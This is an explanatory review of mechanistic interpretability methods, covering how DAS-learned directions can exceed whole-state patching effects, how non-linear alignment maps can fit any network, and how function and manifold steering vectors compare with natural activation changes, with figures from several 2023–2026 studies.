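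At most sites, G has to be measured, but at the readout, the last state before the output, it equals T exactly because the later computation depends only on that state. Any effect above T at the readout is therefore excess.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Write Δ for the source state minus the base state, and w for the gradient of z, which gives the change in z per unit of movement in each direction. To first order, moving the state by a vector v changes z by w · v. Whole-state patching moves the state by Δ, and patching along a direction d of length one moves it by (d · Δ)d, so

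G ≈ w · Δ

e(d) ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

Now take a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, …, dₙ. The vector Δ is the sum of its components along them, which gives

G ≈ e(d₁) + e(d₂) + … + e(dₙ).

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole state, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole state only if copying the rest would move the output in the opposite direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. The input changes only the first number, so Δ = (1, 0), and the output is the sum of both numbers, so w = (1, 1). The most effective direction bisects the angle between Δ and w, at 22.5 degrees to each.

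| What the patch copies | Movement of the state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Best direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The perpendicular remainder | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The best direction moves the first number slightly less than the whole-state patch does, but it also moves the second number, which the input never changes. The remainder has a negative effect (−0.207) only because it moves the second number back, so this value does not indicate a separate mechanism in the network that opposes the answer. If the output depended on the second number alone, whole-state patching would do nothing and the direction's entire effect would be excess, as with a dormant pathway.

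The possible excess depends on the angle θ between Δ and w. For a direction at angle φ from Δ towards w,

e = |w| |Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½ |w| |Δ| [cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)].

This is largest at φ = θ/2. Since G = |w| |Δ| cos θ, the largest possible ratio of e to G is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ).

| Angle between Δ and w | Largest effect of one direction, relative to G |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 45° | 1.21 |
| 60° | 1.50 |
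| 73.1° | 2.22 |
| 79.7° | 3.30 |
| 83.2° | 4.72 |

The last three rows show the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the angles that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured at the readout of real models, on tasks with only two answers. At these angles, most of the difference between two natural states barely affects the choice between the answers, so a learned direction can change the output much more than the whole state does.

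A single direction usually has to work for many pairs of inputs, which can reduce or remove its advantage over whole-state patching. Suppose one pair has w = Δ = (1, 0) and another has w = Δ = (0, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1 on each pair, but patching along any single direction has an average effect of at most ½.

### An edit of ordinary size

The patch moves the state by |d · Δ|, which can't be more than the length of Δ. In the example, the best direction moves the state by 0.92, compared with 1 for the natural change. A researcher who checks the size of the edit will find nothing wrong, because the extra change in the output comes from the direction of the movement.

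At the median angle of 79.7 degrees, the best direction moves the state about 77% as far as the natural change does. The part of that movement perpendicular to Δ is about 49% as long as Δ, close to the maximum of one half. Whether this takes the state out of the natural distribution depends on the other inputs, since some of them may move the state in the same perpendicular direction. An excess therefore shows that the patch did something that copying the source state at that site would not have done, but it does not establish divergence, because each edited state could still look natural.

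### What the loss rewards

Tanyel and Ayvaz call cross-entropy effect-seeking because it keeps falling as the effect grows, until the model is almost certain of the source answer. The squared error (e − T)² is target-aimed because it is lowest when the effect e equals the target T.

In the example where z starts at −3 and T is 6, a patch with e = 6 reproduces the source run's preference and has a cross-entropy of 0.049, computed over only the two answers. A patch with e = 12 lowers the cross-entropy to 0.0001, so training to minimize cross-entropy moves e from 6 toward 12. The squared error is zero for the first patch and 36 for the second.

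CDAS, the variant of DAS that aims at the source run's full next-token probabilities, comes from Yuntai Bao and colleagues (2026). They argued that objectives which maximise the probability of an answer make steering prone to overfitting. With p for the source run's probabilities and q for the patched run's, the loss that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q).

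The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the source run gives "are" a probability of 0.8, a patch that raises it to 0.99 has a positive loss, whereas cross-entropy would be lower at 0.99 than at 0.8. Because CDAS compares the probabilities of all tokens, its best direction need not produce an average effect of exactly T.

All of these objectives train only the patched direction and leave the model's weights frozen.

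### Results at the readout

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS at the readout of fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using tasks that covered grammar, sentiment, facts and IOI. Each of the 1,168 cases was one task in one model. They started training from the same random directions for every loss.

Training with cross-entropy gave a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 T, depending on the model. In 1,124 cases, a search found a direction with an effect significantly above T, and DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of them. With a squared-error loss that targeted T, the effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%. CDAS had median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 T per model, although individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 T. The network, data and starting directions were the same, so the change of loss clearly explains the difference.

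In the thirteen models that don't cap their output scores, the angle formula predicted the largest effect on two-answer tasks from the angle measured before training, with a median error per model of 2.1 to 5.6%. It was less accurate for Gemma-2-9B, which does cap its scores.

There are other possible explanations for an excess, and the experiments address several:

- **A second feature that opposes the answer.** Some CausalGym pairs change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". If the new noun pushed the output back towards the base answer, whole-state patching would look too weak. But with pairs that changed only the number, the median effect was still 1.20 to 2.14 T per model, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 T on the original pairs.
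- **Too little training.** After ten passes through the data instead of one, cross-entropy still exceeded T in 1,102 of the 1,124 cases.
- **Overfitting to the training examples.** DAS exceeded T in all 13 cases with held-out IOI templates and two names, and in 223 of 224 cases with held-out prompts about facts where an excess was possible.

Testing on held-out data doesn't remove the excess because the extra push can be the same for every example. If a direction adds 3 to z for every sentence, it will also add 3 for new ones. Larger shifts in the data reduced the effect. On a test with different grammatical constructions, the median fell to 0.45 T, but in most of those cases the search didn't find any direction that exceeded T either.

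Training with cross-entropy failed to exceed T mainly on sentences where the base answer was "ever". The models gave "ever" a probability of only 0.003 to 0.006, so lowering it further would barely have reduced the loss. On these tasks, most of the possible increase in z came from lowering the score of "ever", and training missed much of that increase.

IOI with twenty names was another exception. A single direction had to work for more than 40 pairs of names, and its effect was far below T in every model. When DAS could patch 16 dimensions, the effect rose to between 1.13 and 1.60 T. Limiting the patch to one dimension can therefore hide an effect above T that a larger subspace would reveal.

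### Results inside the network

At earlier layers, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared each learned direction with the G measured at the same site. They patched the last token of each part of the sentence, at every second layer, in six models with up to a billion parameters. The difference between the two inputs reached 18,221 of these sites. DAS with cross-entropy significantly exceeded G at 16,489 of them (90%), by a median of 0.14 T.

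A small G doesn't necessarily mean that the network doesn't use a site, because another position may hold the same information. They therefore also measured G*, the effect the site adds when patched alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever worked better on the training pairs. DAS still exceeded this stricter reference at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, which they call "off-route", DAS moved the output although G* was not significantly positive. Most of these effects were small (median 0.04 T), but one in ten was above 0.43 T.

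Much of the excess came through attention. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B is given the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" and has to complete it with "great" or "terrible". The source review has "vile" and "hated" in place of "sweet" and "cherished". Copying the whole layer 10 state at the verb moved the answer by 0.09 T, while copying only the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 T. The learned direction made the last position attend more to the verb.

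An attention head gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. If the verb has a weight of 0.01, its score has to rise by about 4.6 for the weight to reach one half. If a is the gradient of this score, whole-state patching changes the score by a · Δ, and patching along d changes it by (a · d)(d · Δ), the same expressions as for the output with a in place of w. Even if a · Δ is zero, so that whole-state patching would not change the attention, patching along a direction between a and Δ can raise the score by up to ½ |a| |Δ|.

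To measure this contribution, the researchers repeated the patches with all later attention weights fixed at their values in the base run. The DAS effect at the verb fell from 0.86 to 0.09 T. Across all sites combined, freezing attention removed 58% of the excess over G but only 10% of G. At the off-route sites, it removed 75% of the DAS effect.

Liu and Chen's clamping test would not have detected this change in attention. The attention weights in these patched runs could still be natural, because the model may pay the same amount of attention to a verb in other sentences, but copying the source state did not produce that amount here.

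### Choosing the right target

Training a direction to produce the full effect T works at the readout because T equals G there. At other sites, the state may carry only a small part of T, but the loss still pushes the direction to produce more than that part. Inside the network, directions trained with squared error against T had effects a median of 0.09 T above G, almost as far above as the 0.11 T for cross-entropy.

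CDAS has the same problem, because its target is the source run's output and not the output after whole-state patching at the site. At the 4,630 sites where G* was not significantly above zero, all three objectives usually produced an effect anyway:

| Objective | Off-route sites, out of 4,630 |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4,300 |
| Squared error aimed at T | 4,354 |
| CDAS | 3,720 |

The effects of CDAS and the squared error were below T at all but 36 of these sites, so a rule that flagged only effects above T would have missed nearly all of them.

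Training on a squared error with the site's own G as the target removed most of the excess. A line fitted to the resulting effects had a slope of 0.91 and an intercept of 0.00 T, compared with 1.46 and 0.22 T for cross-entropy. The untrained difference of means also stayed close to G, with a slope of 0.88, on all tasks except IOI, where a pair's class does not determine its answer.

However, matching G does not guarantee a good direction. In the two-dimensional example, two directions have an effect of exactly 1. One is (1, 0), along which the input changes the state. The other is (1, 1)/√2, the direction that the output depends on. Patching along it moves the state by (0.5, 0.5), even though no input changes the second number. A loss that targets G is the same for both directions. It corrects the size of the effect, which the researcher must already know from whole-state patching.

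### CausalGym's ranking

In CausalGym's published results, DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. The other methods, none of which is trained on the effect of the patch, did so in 112 of 1,740 entries.

An error in the released code affected some of these scores. On 19 of the 29 tasks, the code swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences, which matters when the sentences have different numbers of tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the order and reran those tasks on five model sizes. The score for the difference of means rose from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98 of the whole-state score, and probes did similarly well. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole state, so the error doesn't explain why DAS scores higher.

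Arora and colleagues recognised that DAS can make a model produce arbitrary answers, so they also reported selectivity, which adjusts for performance on a task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, the linear probe beat DAS in all six models with 160 million parameters or more. In Pythia-1b, for example, the probe scored 4.24 and DAS scored 3.34. Selectivity corrects the score for a whole task, but it can't identify the sites where the learned effect exceeds the network's own.

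The difference between sites is clearest in a task about negation. The word "any" can follow "No farmer that contacted no guard has caught", but "some" fits better after "The farmer that contacted no guard has caught". Arora and colleagues concluded that information about the first word moves to "that", then to "has" and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching in a rebuilt map of Pythia-1b supports this. Its effect was largest at the first word up to layer 3, at "that" in layer 4, at "has" up to layer 8, and at "caught" from layer 9.

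DAS had its strongest effect at the first word up to layer 8. From layer 6 onwards, its effects there were 1.1 to 1.4 T, whereas patching the whole state gave at most 0.06 T. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of the DAS effect. Someone who looked only at the DAS map might wrongly conclude that the network still relied on the first word in those layers.

Some scores above 100% are too uncertain to show that a direction has a larger effect than the whole state. Curt Tigges and colleagues reported that a one-dimensional sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8% at a site where whole-state patching gives exactly 100%. A rerun gave 114.7%, but its confidence band extends below 100%, from 85.0% to 137.4%.

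This problem can be missed when patches are scored by accuracy, because two patches that always give the right answer both have an IIA of 100%, even if one has three times the effect of the other. *MIB* also trains DAS with cross-entropy, although it scores most tasks by accuracy. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests inside the network, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 sites, and its accuracy was significantly higher at 8,800 of them. At most of the rest, there was no clear difference in accuracy.

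### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps when reporting the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure G* at the same site, with a confidence interval. At the readout, use T.
2. Report the ratio e/G*. If its interval lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If e is above zero but G* is not, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

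They also recommend freezing attention in every case to see how much of the effect depends on attention. For a given direction and site, the measurements need at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. Their OwnEffect library automates these measurements. The table shows the results of the check for the movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with all effects in units of T.

| Site | DAS effect | G* | DAS effect relative to G* | DAS effect with attention frozen |
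|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | About 0 | Not meaningful | 0.006 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

"Cherished" at layer 10 has a larger DAS effect than "sweet" at layer 2, but G* ranks "sweet" as the more important site. G* can include an effect that a site has only in combination with another word, so the low ratio for "sweet" at layer 2 doesn't count against DAS. At the readout, freezing attention changes nothing because there are no later layers.

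### What whole-state patching can miss

Whole-state patching involves no training, but it can still create a run that no input would produce. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at the adjective and the verb moved the sentiment answer by 120.3% of T at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. Combining those two source states with base states everywhere else had a larger effect than the complete source input. A learned effect above T at such a site therefore isn't necessarily excess, and the comparison has to use G.

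G* can also be too low. It covers only the last token of a part of the sentence and adds at most one other part, so it misses effects that need three parts together or depend on earlier tokens. If a site affects the answer through two routes that cancel, G* measures only the net result. This correctly measures the site's contribution on those inputs, but it doesn't rule out the latent structure that Wu and colleagues had in mind when they defended dormant pathways.

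Comparing a learned subspace with whole-state patching also suits only some hypotheses. In the landmark example, the patch should produce "Paris", but copying the whole state at the final position would also copy "country" and tend to produce "France". A learned subspace should do better here, and its advantage would not be a sign of inflation. Tanyel and Ayvaz avoid this problem by using tasks where the expected answer is the source input's own answer. They note that whole-state patching is expected to fail on benchmark pairs that require other attributes to stay the same.

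Finally, the check measures how large an effect is, but not which pathway produces it. In the three-unit network with a dormant pathway, the misleading direction gives the same output as whole-state patching, so e/G is 1 and the direction passes the check. The first-order theory is also less reliable inside the network than at the readout. At 4,894 sites, at least one DAS run exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. Comparing e with G* directly doesn't depend on that theory.

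### Maps without a linear constraint

All of these excesses come from linear maps, which are a strong restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be any invertible function. They proved that some such map perfectly aligns any algorithm with any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
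- Every layer gives different inputs different states.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

A learned map can do this by acting as a lookup table. In the landmark experiment, the map could give every prompt a unique code and store it twice, once in the "landmark" block and once in the rest of the vector. After a swap, the landmark block holds the source prompt's code and the rest holds the base prompt's code. The inverse map can then return any state that leads to "Paris" for that pair, whether or not the network represents landmarks separately. Every natural state has the same code in both places, so the network doesn't compute the returned state for any prompt, though it may compute one close to it.

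Sutter and colleagues tested how much of this happens in practice by replacing DAS's rotation with an invertible neural network. On IOI, this map reached 100% IIA in Pythia models with random weights. It also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that fail at the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models because it assumes a network that solves the task.

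A flexible map can also remove evidence about where a computation happens. In a small network that checks whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at the first, but non-linear maps worked almost perfectly at every layer.

Held-out data helps more here than it did with the excess. When the training and test sets shared no names, the non-linear map for IOI failed on the new names, as a memorised table would. Sutter and colleagues suggest that such generalisation should be central to these analyses. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores a feature linearly, but otherwise they know of no principled way to choose a map's complexity.

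A linear constraint reduces the risk but does not remove it. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks, it did no better than chance on small ones, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Sutter and colleagues found that even a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the accuracy of the model it was meant to explain.

Removing the learned map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tested every subset of neurons as a location for the variables of two algorithms. Each algorithm had perfect IIA at several locations. Since even a network this small allows so many perfect scores, a perfect score for one hypothesis is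 weak evidence against its rivals.

### Edits meant to make a model safer

Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the same problem could affect edits trained to remove a harmful behaviour. Training rewards such an edit for suppressing the behaviour, so the edit may work through a route the network doesn't normally use and leave the original route in place. It would pass the tests it was trained for, but the behaviour might return on inputs where the new route has less influence.

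They haven't tested this for ablation or steering, which would need a comparable reference. They measured only patches, in models without instruction tuning. Many steering vectors are differences of means. If the states of the two classes differ along a single direction, their theory predicts little or no excess when a researcher patches along such a vector. Steering is a different operation because the researcher chooses how far to move the state, so the natural difference between two inputs no longer limits the edit.

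## Steering vectors much larger than natural changes

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared effective steering vectors with the natural change in the same state when the model does the task without help. The vectors were 77 times as long as that change in one model and 26 times as long in another.

### Building a function vector

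They used function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced. A language model can infer a task from examples in its prompt. After "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", it will usually translate the next word into Spanish. A function vector is meant to trigger the task without those examples:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
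2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "dog" may appear with "gato". The prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Pick the heads with the largest average rise and add together their average outputs for one task.

Todd and colleagues used ten heads for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt had no examples, and from 39.1% to 90.8% when it had shuffled examples.

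The vector may work because it recreates the state that correct examples would have produced. Shih and colleagues call this the correspondence hypothesis. If it is right, copying the natural state into the same site should also work, and the vector should still work when shortened to the length of the natural change.

### Five kinds of edit

The experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B on turning verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English words into Spanish. For each model, a task, layer and vector multiplier that gave a strong effect were chosen using separate prompts, and the comparison was then run on 64 new ones. The vector was added at the last token, after layer 7 of 28 in Qwen with a multiplier of 15, and after layer 8 of 32 in Llama with a multiplier of 10.

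The base input was always a shuffled prompt, and the source input was the same prompt with the examples paired correctly. Each edit's score was the increase it caused in the log-odds of the right answer over another answer from the same task, such as "went" over "ate", divided by the increase from a reference edit. The reference edit patched the last token's state at the chosen layer and every later one. It raised the log-odds by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, multiplying the odds by about 82 and 14 respectively.

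| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural states at all remaining layers (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Natural state at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| *Other directions, at the function vector's full length:* | | |
| This prompt's natural change | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change on other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
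| Another task's function vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The reference edit produced the right answer on all 64 prompts in both models, partly because its last patch is at the readout, which makes the model predict the first answer token exactly as in the source run. The reference edit's effect is therefore close to the total effect of switching prompts, and a patch at one early layer could easily have a much smaller effect.

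The lengths alone are enough to reject the hypothesis at these two sites. In Qwen, the function vector had a length of 210.80, while the median distance between the base and source states was 2.74. Adding the vector therefore leaves a typical base state at least 208 away from the source state it was supposed to recreate, regardless of the vector's direction. In Llama, the vector's length was 20.22 and the median distance was 0.78.

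The result at natural length adds little to this. Copying the natural state had almost no effect, so a vector of the same length would probably do little even if it pointed exactly at that state. The drop is also about what one would expect if the effect were proportional to length. In Qwen, the expected effect is 0.544 divided by 77, or 0.0071, and the measured effect was 0.0073. In Llama, the expected effect is 0.032, which is higher than the measured 0.017 but within its confidence interval. The shorter vector may therefore work in the same way as the long one, only more weakly.

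### How unusual the lengths are

Much of the length comes from the multipliers. The reported lengths appear to include them. If so, the vectors were about 14 and 2 units long before multiplication, or 5 and 2.6 times the natural change. Todd and colleagues added their vectors without a multiplier.

Other steering experiments have used smaller multipliers. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, subtracted a model's average state on prompts without examples from its average state on prompts with examples, and added 0.5 to 5 times the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on naming capital cities to as much as 88%. A factor of 77 may therefore not be typical, although the smallest effective edit is unknown because Nadaf reports the best result over all multipliers and layers. Nadaf's vectors were about 280 units long in Gemma-2-9B and about 10 in Mistral-7B, so a vector's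 length also means little without a natural change to compare it with.

The natural change in this experiment is small partly because the two prompts contain the same words and the same question, and differ only in how the examples are paired. States at the last token of unrelated texts may be much further apart, so a vector 77 times as long as this change is not necessarily 77 times the width of the natural distribution. Shih and colleagues did not measure that distribution, and they call the steered state unnatural only in comparison with the change between the two matched prompts.

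Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, define out-of-distribution much more broadly. They prove, under assumptions about the network's parameters and activation functions, that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt's state exactly. There are only countably many possible prompts, so their states form a countable set in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of them will almost never produce another. This holds for vectors of any length, even those too short to affect the output, so it doesn't separate harmful edits from harmless ones. The distance from natural states is more informative, and methods such as the one in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* try to keep it small.

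### Equally long vectors in other directions

In Llama, the function vector's effect depended on its direction, not just its length. The function vector had an effect of 0.824, while vectors of the same length in the four other directions had effects from −0.316 to 0.085. Even scaling the natural change up to that length did not help.

Qwen was much less selective than Llama. Three of the other directions worked about as well as the function vector, including one built for a different task, and only the random direction was clearly weaker. This may be because the wrong answer in each comparison was also a past-tense verb, so an edit could score well just by reducing the influence of the misleading examples, without conveying anything about the past tense. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The task, layer and multiplier also differed between the models, so the contrast may not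 hold for Qwen and Llama in general.

A steering vector that works may also not be the only one that does. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) built vectors for traits such as politeness in two ways, from a difference of averages and from the direction of greatest variation. The two vectors for a trait often pointed in very different directions, but automated classifiers gave the steered texts similar scores. The scores could also be similar because neither vector had much effect, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with unsteered text would be.

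### Why the natural state did so little

The one-layer patch may have failed because it was applied at too early a layer. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model doesn't use the last token's state to represent the task. The function vector for Qwen combines three heads in layers 16 to 18, and the one for Llama uses a single head in layer 13. In an ordinary run, none of these heads has written to the residual stream by layer 7 or 8, so the natural state there may contain little information about the task. The function vector supplies the heads' output several layers early.

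Patching a natural state at a later layer can work well. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the last token's state at a middle layer from a prompt with examples and copied it into a prompt without any. Across seven models, this preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the examples gave. Their tasks included the two that Shih and colleagues used:

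| LLaMA 13B | No examples | No examples, natural state patched | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| English to Spanish | 5% | 78% | 82% |

Hendel and colleagues chose the layer where patching worked best, while Shih and colleagues chose the layer where steering worked best. The prompts also differed, and shuffled examples can keep misleading the model after the patch. The difference in prompts is probably not the main reason for the different results, because accuracy on the patched task was still 77 to 95% when Hendel and colleagues patched the state for one task into a prompt with examples of another.

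The position of the patch also matters. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* patched average states from one task into prompts for another in Llama-3.2-3B. Patching only the last token of the examples or the first token of the question never transferred the task at any of the 28 layers. Patching all the tokens of the examples at layer 8 transferred it in 96% of trials for the best pair of tasks. When only the examples' answers were patched, the average over 56 pairs was 16.7%. Hendel and colleagues patched a different single position, the token right before the answer.

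In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier could identify the task from the states of many tokens in the prompt, but mostly only the state at the colon before an answer could transfer the task to another prompt. Even that state recovered less than half of the accuracy on two counting tasks. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) similarly reports that patching one token worked for recalling facts but not for sorting items into categories, where information about the rule was spread over the answers of all the examples. An edit at one site can therefore be natural and still have no effect, even though the model uses that site together with others.

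### What happens to the vector in later layers

The function vector might still set up a lasting task state once a few layers have processed it. To check, Shih and colleagues added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. In all fourteen cases they tried, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they delayed the subtraction until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. The layers in between had apparently not turned the vector into a task state that could persist without it.

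Another experiment tested whether the vector means something like "choose the correct answer". It gave the model two arbitrary labels and varied which one stood for the right answer. In Qwen, the vector changed the score of label 0 relative to label 1 by about −1.41 when label 0 was right, and by −0.78 when label 1 was right. It pushed the model towards label 1 in both cases, so at least part of its effect depended on the label itself, not on what the label stood for.

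Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a clearer case in four other models. They built vectors from questions about social norms in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected behaviour. They then changed the letters so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. Without this change, a test can't distinguish steering towards a letter from steering towards its meaning. On average, the vectors moved the score by 3.00 towards the original target letter, but by −0.33 towards the original target meaning. On another set of moral judgements, the vectors mostly followed the meaning, so the result depends on the dataset.

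### An edit that later steps use

Shih and colleagues also created a case in which an edit does change a state that the model computes with. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves through eight possible states and to write down the state after each move. A state consists of two visible bits and a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. A simplified set of rules might be:

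- Move *a* flips the first visible bit.
- Move *b* flips the second visible bit, and also flips the hidden bit if the first visible bit is 1.

If all the bits start at 0, applying *a* and *b* in either order gives visible bits 11, but the hidden bit is 1 if *a* comes first and 0 if *b* does. The experiments used two rule sets of this kind, which correspond to the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈.

They gave the model a correct record of the states so far, then edited the layer 12 state at the token for the current hidden bit without changing the written token. The edit was

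ĥ = h + P(μ_new − μ_old),

where μ_old and μ_new are the average activations for the current state and for the same state with its hidden bit flipped. P keeps only the part of their difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. This edit can't be longer than the difference between two natural averages.

Suppose the record shows 11 with hidden bit 1, an edit changes the hidden bit to 0, and the next move is *b*. The correct next hidden bit is 0 for the written state and 1 for the edited state. The model's next bit followed the edited state in 80% of cases for Q₈ and 91% for D₈, compared with about 2% after similar edits in a random subspace or outside the chosen one. Editing one dimension was enough for Q₈, and editing two was enough for D₈. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B followed the edited state in 93% and 94% of cases.

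The move-swap test keeps the edited state and changes the next move. This rules out the possibility that the edit merely pushed the model towards one answer. In the example, the right bit for the edited state is 1 after *b* but 0 after *a*, so an edit that always favoured 1 would fail half the time. The model gave the bit for the actual move more often than the bit for the other move, by 57 percentage points for Q₈ and 68 for D₈. The edit contains no information about the next move, so the model must have combined the edited state with the move.

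In another control, they copied in the state from a real run where a different move came next, so the bit that followed in that run was wrong for the current move. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases for Q₈ and 90% for D₈, so the copied state was not just supplying a precomputed answer.

Neither control rules out the possibility that the edit only reverses whichever bit the model is about to write. Such an edit would pass every test, because under both rule sets, flipping the current hidden bit always flips the next one, whatever the move. Testing a variable that different moves transform in different ways would distinguish this from an edit to the hidden bit itself. When the model wrote its own record, its final answer also followed the edited state in 72% of cases for Q₈ and 85% for D₈, but later steps could have used the altered bit the model had just written.

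### Comparing the two kinds of edit

A function vector built for the Q₈ model produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the subspace edit. But the vector was 2.19 times as long, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Shih and colleagues conclude that the vector does not write directly to the state they had identified.

The two edits may have more in common than this suggests. A random direction would have only about 0.4% of its squared length in that subspace. The median cosine similarity between the edits was 0.254, and multiplying this by 2.19 gives 0.56. So the function vector moves the state roughly half as far in the subspace edit's direction as the subspace edit does, while also moving it a long way in other directions. The shared component might account for much of the function vector's success. Steering with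 the vector after removing that component would test this.

The editable state came from the training objective of the model under study. When Shih and colleagues edited the hidden bit in the original Qwen model and in a version trained on the same moves but only the final answers, both models stayed at chance. For Q₈, a probe predicted the next hidden bit from their activations with only 54% and 52% accuracy, compared with 97% for the model trained on every step. The first two models probably weren't computing the next state, so the edit had no computation to redirect. Training on the written steps taught the model how to compute the state and where to store it. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can have an editable state, but a model without this training may do the same task differently.

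## Steering along the shape of natural activations

An edit can leave the natural distribution by going too far, as the function vectors did. It can also leave by going straight where the natural states curve. Suppose a model's average states for the seven weekdays lie evenly around a circle with a radius of 1, and someone steers the model from Monday to Thursday. The straight path cuts through the inside of the circle, and its midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. The path along the circle goes past Tuesday and Wednesday instead. The two midpoints are at these distances from the average state for each day:

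| Day | Midpoint of the straight path | Midpoint of the path along the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, Thursday | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| Tuesday, Wednesday | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Friday, Sunday | 1.15 | 1.80 |
| Saturday | 1.22 | 2.00 |

The midpoint of the straight path isn't close to any day, so it is hard to predict what the later layers will compute from it. Between neighbouring days the two paths barely differ, because the straight one stays at least 0.90 from the centre.

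### Fitting a curve to natural states

Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) steered along fitted curves in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with similar questions about months, letters and people's ages. They edited the residual stream at the last token after layer 28 of 32, and fitted the curve as follows:

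1. Run the model on every question of one kind and record the states. There are 49 weekday questions, one for each combination of a starting day and a number from one to seven.
2. Use PCA to reduce each state from 4,096 numbers to the 64 directions in which the states vary most.
3. Average the states of all questions with the same answer. The weekday questions give seven averages.
4. Give each average a position along the curve. For weekdays and months, this is its angle around the loop that the averages form in the first two directions. For letters and ages, it is the known order.
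5. Draw a smooth curve, called a cubic spline, exactly through the averages. For weekdays and months, the curve closes on itself.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each answer, they computed the average probability of each possible answer, plus one entry for all other tokens combined. They then took square roots, so that ordinary distance between the results equals, up to a constant factor, the Hellinger distance, a standard distance between probability distributions.

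Distances along the two curves were almost proportional. The table gives their correlation, and the correlation when distances between the states are measured along straight lines instead of the curve.

| Task | Along the fitted curve | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

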